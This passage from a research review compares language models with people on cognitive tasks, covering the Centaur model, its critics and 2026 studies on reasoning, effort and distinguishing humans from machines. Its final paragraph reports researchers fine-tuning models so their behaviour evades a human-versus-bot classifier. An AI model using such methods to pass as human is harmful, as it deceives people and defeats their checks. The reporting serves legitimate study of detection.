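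Binz and colleagues ran generative tests on three tasks. In the horizon task, Centaur earned about as much as people did (54.1 points against 52.8) and showed a similar level of directed exploration. In the two-step task, some of its runs looked like pure habit, some like pure planning and some like a mixture, as people's do. In the third task, which involves predicting another player's moves in simple games, Centaur was right 64% of the time about people but only 35% about an artificial agent. Participants in the original study had also struggled to predict the agent. Binz told The New York Times (2025) that Centaur must therefore have picked up something important about human cognition. A model trained on human choices might also be expected to predict people better than an artificial agent.

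Namazova and colleagues got worse results. They ran a reversal task in which one machine paid out 80% of the time and the other 20%, with the odds swapping after trial 50. Centaur switched only weakly, and in some runs it never switched. An instruction-following version of Llama adapted more clearly, although it was worse at prediction.

But Namazova and colleagues simulated the benchmark for this task instead of using human data. They used a Rescorla-Wagner model, which moves its estimate of each machine's value part of the way towards the latest reward, and chose its parameters themselves. People generally switch after a few trials, so a run in which Centaur sticks with the worse machine for 50 trials is a bad sign. It is less clear how far Centaur as a whole falls short of people, since some participants may also be slow to switch.

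They did have human data for the horizon task, and their result seems to conflict with that of Binz and colleagues. People pick the better machine less often at the start of long games, while they explore. Centaur did not show this drop, and it improved less than people did afterwards.

Both results could be correct, because the two teams measured different things. Binz and colleagues compared total reward and an "information bonus", a fitted measure of directed exploration. Namazova and colleagues counted how often the player chose the machine with the higher true average, which depends on exploration, learning and random error. In a separate set of benchmark tasks, Binz and colleagues found that Centaur's directed exploration was closer than Llama's to people's, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.3). The evidence that Centaur explores as people do is therefore mixed.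 Matching people's average reward adds little, since GPT-3 had outscored people without directed exploration.

### New stories, tasks and instructions

Binz and colleagues also tested Centaur on three experiments outside Psych-101. The first was a version of the two-step task with magic carpets, whereas the training data had only the version with spaceships. The second was a game with three slot machines, whereas the training data had games with two machines and with more than three, but none with three. The third used logical reasoning questions from a law school admission test. The table converts the scores into typical probabilities of the choice people made.

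| Experiment | Centaur | Llama | Cognitive model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-step task, new story | 60% | 53% | 54% |
| Three slot machines | 66% | 54% | 38% |
| Logical reasoning | 19% | 15% | none available |

The cognitive model's poor result with three machines, where guessing would give 33%, is weak evidence about such models in general, because Binz and colleagues reused parameters they had fitted to the two-machine horizon task. The comparison with Llama is more informative. Centaur also beat Llama in six other experiments, though the difference was not significant in one of them, which involved a long sequence of decisions.

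Namazova and colleagues chose a harder case, the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test. The player matches cards by colour, shape or number without being told which rule applies, and the rule changes from time to time. When playing alone, Centaur made many more errors than people did. It often kept using a rule after feedback that the rule was wrong, or dropped one after feedback that it was right. A cognitive model also predicted people's choices better than Centaur did, but it had the advantage of being fitted to other participants in the same experiment, while Centaur had not been trained on the task.

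Science (2025) reported that in tests by the psychologist Jeffrey Bowers and his team, Centaur could recall up to 256 digits, while people commonly manage about seven, and could be made to give reaction times of 1 millisecond. In *Centaur: A model without a theory* (2025), Bowers, Puebla and colleagues argue that Binz and colleagues did not test Centaur severely enough, and that the model lacks the most basic limits of human cognition.

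Some Psych-101 transcripts include reaction times, so Centaur can write "in 381.0ms" as part of its output. Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025) note in *Not Even Wrong* that such a number is only the next predicted token, not a measure of how long Centaur took. An output of 1 millisecond would therefore be a poor prediction of a person's reaction time, not evidence of superhuman speed.

The digits are a more serious problem because Psych-101 includes digit-span experiments, which measure this limit. Centaur has the whole list in its input and can copy it. A person with the list on the page could do the same, and Orr and colleagues point out that nobody has given human participants the text versions of these experiments. But Binz and colleagues propose using Centaur to try out new experiments before running them on people, and for that it has to predict what people do in the original experiment,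 where they can't look back at the list.

Later studies give some support to the claim that Centaur generalises. In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) introduced Psych-201, a larger dataset of 25.9 million responses from 208,021 participants. Zhu, one of Centaur's critics, is a co-author. The team found that models trained further to follow instructions, reason or process images usually predicted people's responses slightly worse than their base models did. Centaur, which was trained further on human choices, did better on new tasks, with an average gain of 0.28 standard deviations.

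Oh and Gobet found that, with large enough adapters, a model with 0.6 billion weights matched their reproduction of Centaur at predicting new participants' choices in familiar experiments. On 18 experiments from outside Psych-101, however, larger models did clearly better. On familiar experiments, all fourteen models trained on Psych-101 beat the best model without that training, which had 14 billion weights, but only three beat it on the outside experiments. Training on Psych-101 therefore helps much more reliably in predicting new people's choices in familiar experiments than in predicting choices in new kinds of experiment.

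### Response times and brain activity

People tend to take longer to choose when they are less certain, a regularity known as Hick's law. Binz and colleagues calculated the entropy of each model's predictions, which is highest when all options are predicted to be equally likely, and used it to predict nearly four million response times. Statistical models based on Centaur's entropies accounted for 87% of the variation, compared with 77% for the cognitive models and 75% for Llama.

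In *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026) object that this result adds no independent evidence, because the entropies come from the same probabilities that Centaur uses to predict choices. The objection is mostly right. The result shows that Centaur's uncertainty tracks how hard people find a choice, but Centaur does not spend longer on hard choices.

The brain-activity claim rests mainly on scans of 94 people playing the two-step task. Binz and colleagues recorded the numbers inside Centaur as it read each person's game, then used them in a regression to predict activity in each brain region. Centaur's numbers predicted the scans better than Llama's. In a second dataset, from five people reading sentences, Centaur's advantage was tiny and not significant in any single layer of the network.

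Orr and colleagues ask whether Centaur predicts brain activity better than Llama only because it predicts behaviour better. In support of this suspicion, the most accurate predictions were for the left motor cortex, which controls the right hand, and participants had pressed the buttons with that hand. Binz and colleagues offer the same explanation for that region. However, Centaur also predicted activity better than Llama in the accumbens, where the original study had found responses to unexpected rewards, so button presses may not account for the whole improvement.

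Da Pelo and colleagues tried to show that high correlations with brain scans are easy to get. They asked general-purpose models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro to write down activity values for 14 brain regions at each decision, and these correlated with the human values at 0.86 to 0.93. Centaur's best correlation was about 0.37, but Da Pelo and colleagues acknowledge that the figures are not comparable. They compared the pattern across regions at one moment, whereas Binz and colleagues predicted how activity in each region varied during the game. The general-purpose models had also seen an example of the pattern and could have scored well by repeating it. The experiment gives good reason to be cautious about one kind of correlation, but it does little to undermine Centaur's result.

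Their behavioural comparison has a similar weakness. General-purpose models came close to Centaur's score on the two-step task (0.54 for the best of them, 0.51 for Centaur), but they had access to each round's rewards. When Da Pelo and colleagues removed this information, the two models they retested fell almost to chance.

### Prediction and explanation

Even perfect predictions would not show that Centaur helps explain the mind, and Bowers argued in Science that its internal workings are completely unlike a person's. Orr and colleagues add that a theory of cognition must rule some things out. For example, no serious theory allows people to remember long lists better than short ones, but a model like Centaur could learn that pattern as easily as the real one if the data contained it. If Centaur's predictions had failed, it would also be unclear which idea about the mind to give up. *Zenons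 Demon and the Denial of Domain-Generality* (2026) questions whether Centaur is general at all, since its only task in all 160 experiments is to continue a story about someone taking part in an experiment.

Binz and colleagues' best answer is an example of using Centaur to improve a model that people can understand. In one experiment, participants chose between two products after seeing which of four experts, who differed in reliability, had rated each one positively. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 generated a rule from the data: choose the product with more positive ratings and, in a tie, follow the most reliable expert. The researchers compared models by the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which penalises poor fit and extra parameters, so lower scores are better. The rule scored 181.7, and Centaur scored 72.5.

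They then looked at choices that Centaur predicted well and the rule did not. In these cases, people had picked the product with fewer positive ratings because a more reliable expert liked it. The researchers replaced the strict rule with a weighted average of two strategies, one that counts all experts equally and one that favours the most reliable. The new model had only two adjustable parameters and scored 71.7, doing about as well as Centaur.

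The researchers used Centaur to find where their explanation of these choices was failing, though the model did not explain the choices itself. Oh and Gobet recommend using such models the same way, as estimates of how much of people's behaviour is predictable at all.

The example also shows that a good fit does not prove an explanation correct. Binz and colleagues conclude that people combine two simple strategies instead of adding up weighted ratings. In their equation, one strategy gives the four experts weights of 1, 1, 1 and 1, and the other gives them 1, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125. An equal mixture of the two is a weighted sum with weights of 1, 0.75, 0.625 and 0.5625. The new model therefore makes the same predictions as a weighted sum with adjustable weights. The data favour it over the fixed weights the researchers tried first (0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6), but cannot show whether people mix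 two strategies or use one.

Centaur's developers do not appear to have published a point-by-point reply to their critics. The closest thing to one is *Toward an automated science of the mind* (Jagadish, Rmus and colleagues, 2026), which Binz and Schulz co-wrote. It lists shortcuts as an open problem, citing Xie and Zhu, and acknowledges that scientists still debate how well such models generalise. It recommends using the models to generate hypotheses and then testing those hypotheses on people.

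Jagadish and colleagues are also working on a successor, trained on more kinds of experiment and on information about each participant, such as age, nationality and questionnaire scores. Adding such details to the text hardly helped existing models predict individuals in Psych-201, so the successor will have to learn in training how they relate to people's choices.

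## People and newer models compared on the same problems (2026)

Several studies published in 2026 compared people with newer models on the same problems, or on versions adapted to text or screenshots. Earlier, McCoy and colleagues had not given people the problems that models got wrong, and most tests of Centaur had used data from previous experiments. Even the newest models in the 2026 studies, such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, now have more capable successors.

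### Everyday reasoning

Suppose there is soup on the table and Ali turns on the stove. When asked whether the soup gets warmer or colder, people and language models often answer "warmer", but it gets colder because it isn't on the stove.

In *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, Zach Studdiford and Gary Lupyan used 433 items to test 142 people and 46 models. Each person answered 55 items, and people chose the right one of two answers 71% of the time. For the 42 models with downloadable weights, the researchers measured how strongly each model's output favored the right answer, using the scores a model gives to candidate words before converting them to probabilities.

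The items fell into 22 groups by topic and format. Across these groups, the preferences of Gemma 4 12B, the Google model that matched people best, correlated with human accuracy at 0.89. Among items within a group, the link was much weaker. Averaged over the 42 models, human accuracy was 2.7 percentage points higher on items where a model's preference was one standard deviation stronger. Simple word statistics explain very little of this link, since the difference fell only to 2.6 points when the researchers allowed for how common an item's three-word sequences were and how well GPT-2, a small older model, predicted its text.

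The pattern of errors suggests that people also depend on familiar situations. If Chicago or a painting is north of Ali, it is still north of Ali after Ali turns around. Someone applying this rule should do equally well with distant places and nearby objects, but people got 64% of the items about places right and 58% of those about objects. In other items, 79% of people recognised that coffee on the table would get colder when Ali turned on the stove, but less than 1% did so for stew. Carelessness probably doesn't explain the errors, because people who saw a missed item again tended to repeat the mistake.

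Some of these answers may not be mistakes, however. A storyteller who mentions a stove usually has a reason, so a reader might assume that Ali is about to heat the stew. That reading still draws on familiar situations, but it would be a sensible interpretation, not a failure to understand causes. Studdiford and Lupyan acknowledge that the items are somewhat ambiguous.

A correlation across items also cannot show that the same items are hard for people and models for the same reason. The models may have learned people's expectations from human writing. Stella and colleagues had raised the same concern about biases.

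To look for a mechanism, the researchers switched off some of Gemma's attention heads, small components that carry information between words. Switching off the heads most sensitive to irrelevant details, such as whether the object was a painting or a mountain, made Gemma's answers much less like people's. Switching off those most sensitive to relevant relations, such as north or south, had less of this effect than switching off heads at random. This is good evidence that Gemma's resemblance to people depends on its sensitivity to irrelevant details. But the researchers did no such experiment on people, so the "shared mechanisms" in the paper's subtitle remain a conjecture about people.

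The most accurate models resembled people less. DeepSeek-R1 answered 90% of the items correctly and GPT-5.2 answered 87%. Both avoided many common human errors, as ChatGPT had on Hagendorff and colleagues' trick questions.

### Judgements of likelihood

Kamath, Madathil and colleagues (2026), in *Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences*, had participants rate from 0 to 100 how likely something was, rather than choose between a right and a wrong answer. In one item, there is a drought, and participants rate how likely it is that the crops died as a result. Between 25 and 30 people rated each of the 210 items. Eight reasoning models, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, rated each item 30 times.

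The researchers compared the two sets of ratings by their Wasserstein distance, the average number of points the ratings in one set would have to move to match the other set. If three people answered 40, 50 and 60 and a model answered 80 three times, the distance would be 30. For a baseline, a new group of people rated 30 of the items. Their ratings were far closer to the first group's than the models' were.

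Models agreed with people about effects that were very likely or very unlikely. They rarely gave ratings near the middle of the scale, even when the typical human rating was there. Their ratings also almost never varied as much as people's. Raising the temperature, which makes a model's output more random, led to endless nonsense before the ratings varied as much as people's. Telling a model to answer as a particular person, such as a factory worker in Detroit nearing retirement, made little difference.

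The comparison of variation is not quite fair, because it sets about 28 people against one model answering 30 times. One person answering the same question 30 times would probably vary less than 28 people do. Binz and Schulz had raised this problem with GPT-3 when they asked whether a model should count as one participant or many. Pooling the ratings of all the models is fairer, and doing so narrowed the gap but did not close it. The missing middle ratings are stronger evidence of a difference, because they concern the typical answer and not only the spread.

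These results and the close match that Studdiford and Lupyan found could both be correct, although they seem to conflict. A model could put the items in the same order as people do but push every rating towards 0 or 100, so that its ratings correlated well with people's but were far from them in value. The models also differed. Kamath and colleagues tested only reasoning models in their main comparison, while Gemma 4 12B, the model that best matched people in Studdiford and Lupyan's study, answered immediately and was right only 61% of the time.

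### Length of reasoning and time to answer

Psychologists often judge a problem's difficulty by response time, and McCoy and colleagues had used o1's token counts in much the same way. In November 2025, MIT News described a study by de Varda and colleagues, which found that the problems that require the most processing from reasoning models also take people the longest.

Hu and Wang (2026), in *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial*, give the study's correlations for DeepSeek-R1 as 0.57 on average between problems of the same type and 0.97 between types of problem. The second figure is less impressive than it looks because it rests on only seven averages, for tasks ranging from arithmetic to abstract visual puzzles, and almost any sensible measure of difficulty would put arithmetic well below the puzzles.

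Kamath and colleagues found a weaker link between how long models reasoned about an item and how difficult people found it. Gemini 3 reasoned longer about items on which people disagreed more, with a correlation of 0.50, the highest for any model. The highest correlation between reasoning length and human response time was only 0.25, for Qwen3. But response time was a rough measure of difficulty in this experiment, since even people's disagreement about an item correlated at only 0.31 with how long they took over it.

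*Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (Arthur, 2026) reported more favourable results. Arthur gave 120 people and seven reasoning models the beginning and end of short stories and asked which of two events better explained what happened in between. One story begins with Alec working at a renaissance fair and ends with "they had to make it seem like part of the act". The options are that Alec jumped up in front of everyone or that his phone rang during a performance, and the second is correct.

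After controlling for text length, Arthur found correlations between 0.23 and 0.55 for the reasoning models. DeepSeek-V3, which is not a reasoning model, had a correlation of 0.20 when told to think step by step. The difference from DeepSeek-R1's 0.33 was not statistically significant, so it is unclear how much of the match comes from reasoning models' special training.

People and models also tended to fail on the same items, with a correlation of 0.67. Arthur takes this as a sign that the models are reasoning rather than recalling memorised answers. But on the items that at least three quarters of the models got wrong, people were right only 49% of the time, no better than guessing. Some of these items may have had two defensible answers, as the one about Alec arguably does.

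In *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist*, Wang (2026) re-examined the data of de Varda and colleagues by comparing successes and failures on the same problem. On visual puzzles in which the solver fills in a grid, people's successful attempts took about a quarter longer than their failures, while models wrote more when they failed. One likely reason people's failures were shorter is that some people give up early. In the fastest quarter of human failures, the typical person had made 16 changes to the grid, compared with 79 in the slowest quarter.

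A correlation between average times would not reveal this difference. But each model tried each puzzle only once, so Wang had to compare different models on the same puzzle instead of repeated attempts by one model. The pattern was also less clear on a task about relations between objects, where successful attempts were longer for both people and models when Wang analysed them separately, though each model made only five to eight errors.

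Critics have also questioned whether the length of reasoning measures effort, since models sometimes write a great deal about problems as easy as 2 + 2. Hu and Wang tested two OpenAI models at low, medium and high reasoning effort and found nearly the same match with human response times at each setting. This was a weak test because the setting hardly changed how much the models wrote, especially in arithmetic. A more informative result was that both people and models generally took longer over harder sums, such as those with three numbers instead of two.

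*Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty* (2025), which concerns content moderation decisions, warns that correlations of this kind do not show that people and models use the same algorithm. De Varda and colleagues have not claimed that the algorithms are the same. Hu and Wang report that, in replies to critics, they defend the match as a reliable pattern in behaviour and take no position on the underlying steps.

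### Gathering evidence and using it

All these tasks give participants the evidence, but in everyday life people often have to find it themselves. In *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models*, Guiomar, Torre and colleagues (2026) designed a game that measures separately how well players gather evidence and how well they draw conclusions from it. Players press one of four buttons, A to D, and see red or green. One button gives red 90% of the time, and each of the others gives red 50% of the time. Players have between 2 and 15 presses, with up to three buttons blocked in any round. They must then name the biased button, and only this final answer counts.

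At the start, each button has a 25% chance of being the biased one. If the player presses A and sees red, A's chance rises to

0.25 × 0.9 / (0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.5) = 37.5%.

A second red raises it to 52%, while a green on the first press would have lowered it to about 6%. The best strategy is to always press the available button with the highest chance, then name the button with the highest chance at the end. A player who does this wins 67.8% of games.

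For each player, Guiomar and colleagues calculated how often an ideal reasoner would have won using the results of that player's own presses. The sampling loss is the difference between 67.8% and this figure, and it measures how much the player lost by gathering poor evidence. The inference loss is the difference between this figure and the player's actual success rate, and it measures how much the player lost by using the evidence badly.

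The 46 people who finished all 100 of their games won about 61% of them, losing 1.5 percentage points through sampling and 5.8 through inference. Eight models using extended reasoning won about 60% on average, losing 5.1 points through sampling and 2.9 through inference. People were better at gathering evidence, while the models were better at using it.

Extended reasoning reduced these models' inference loss by 10.9 points but their sampling loss by only 3.0. The smaller drop in sampling loss does not seem to come from too little reasoning about the presses, since OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, for example, wrote more before each press than before its final answer. The models had higher sampling loss than people in all 36 combinations of model and setting tested, though one difference was not significant.

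Part of the gap could come from the text version of the game, which let models waste a press on a blocked button. People used a graphical version that prevented this. But extended reasoning still helped inference much more than it helped sampling when the researchers excluded games with invalid presses.

A more serious limitation is that the study used only one set of odds, for which the best way to gather evidence is to keep pressing the current favourite. People may do this out of habit anyway. The same habit would hurt their performance in the horizon task, where a less familiar option can be worth trying for what it reveals. People gathered evidence better than these models in this game, but that may not hold in games that reward exploration.

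### Telling people from machines

In *Process Matters More Than Output for Distinguishing Humans from Machines*, Rmus, Hardy and colleagues (2026) asked whether behaviour during a task can identify a machine when its score cannot. They used 30 tasks that each took less than a minute. They collected sessions from 97 people, and 50 sessions each from GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The models received screenshots and replied with actions that a program carried out in the browser.

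In the Iowa Gambling Task, a player draws ten cards from four decks that differ in risk and reward, and the score is the money won. To describe how players chose, Rmus and colleagues measured how often the player stayed with a deck after a win or left it after a loss, and how evenly the player spread their choices. In memory tasks they measured whether players remembered the first and last items best, and in mental rotation they measured how accuracy changed with the angle. On the image puzzles that websites use to block bots, people and models scored about the same, but the order in which they clicked the squares distinguished the models from the people.

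People's and models' scores did not differ significantly on 13 of the 30 tasks. For each task, the team trained a classifier, a program that learns to tell human sessions from machine sessions. They measured its success by the AUC, the probability that it rates a randomly chosen human session as more human than a randomly chosen machine session. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. On those 13 tasks, the classifiers averaged 0.88 when they used the process measures and 0.55 when they used only the score.

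The low figure for scores is expected because the researchers chose these 13 tasks for having similar scores. The 0.88 is more informative, but the classifiers were tested on new sessions from the same three models they had learned from, so they might do worse on an unfamiliar model. Some measures, such as the precision of clicks, may also reflect how the models controlled the browser rather than how they solved the task. Three of the four authors work for a company called Proof of Human.

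Like Guiomar and colleagues' study, this one found that people and models can earn similar scores in different ways. Studdiford and Lupyan's results are consistent with this, since their most accurate models were less like people. However, Studdiford and Lupyan infer from shared errors that people and models reason in a similar way, while the other two studies, which examined behaviour during a task, found differences that a list of right and wrong answers would not reveal.

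The findings on Centaur are harder to reconcile. Guiomar and colleagues found that Centaur models did little better than chance at the button game and no better than comparable Llama models. But in three tasks that Rmus and colleagues could present as text, Centaur's process measures differed from people's by 0.44 standard deviations on average, compared with 1.07 for Gemini, the closest of the three general-purpose models. A classifier identified 44% of Centaur's sessions as human, compared with at most 20% of the other models' sessions.

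Centaur may imitate people better in some games than in others. But the classifier was not trained on Centaur's sessions, so it may have labeled some of them human only because they did not resemble those of the machines in its training data.

Rmus and colleagues then tried to train models to pass as human. They fine-tuned models on people's choices in one task and added a penalty that grew as the models' process measures moved away from the human average. The classifier labeled an average of 66% of these models' sessions as human, and 90.5% of the largest model's. The average fell to 39% when the classifier used measures that had not been part of the penalty, and to 20% when the models did a different task.
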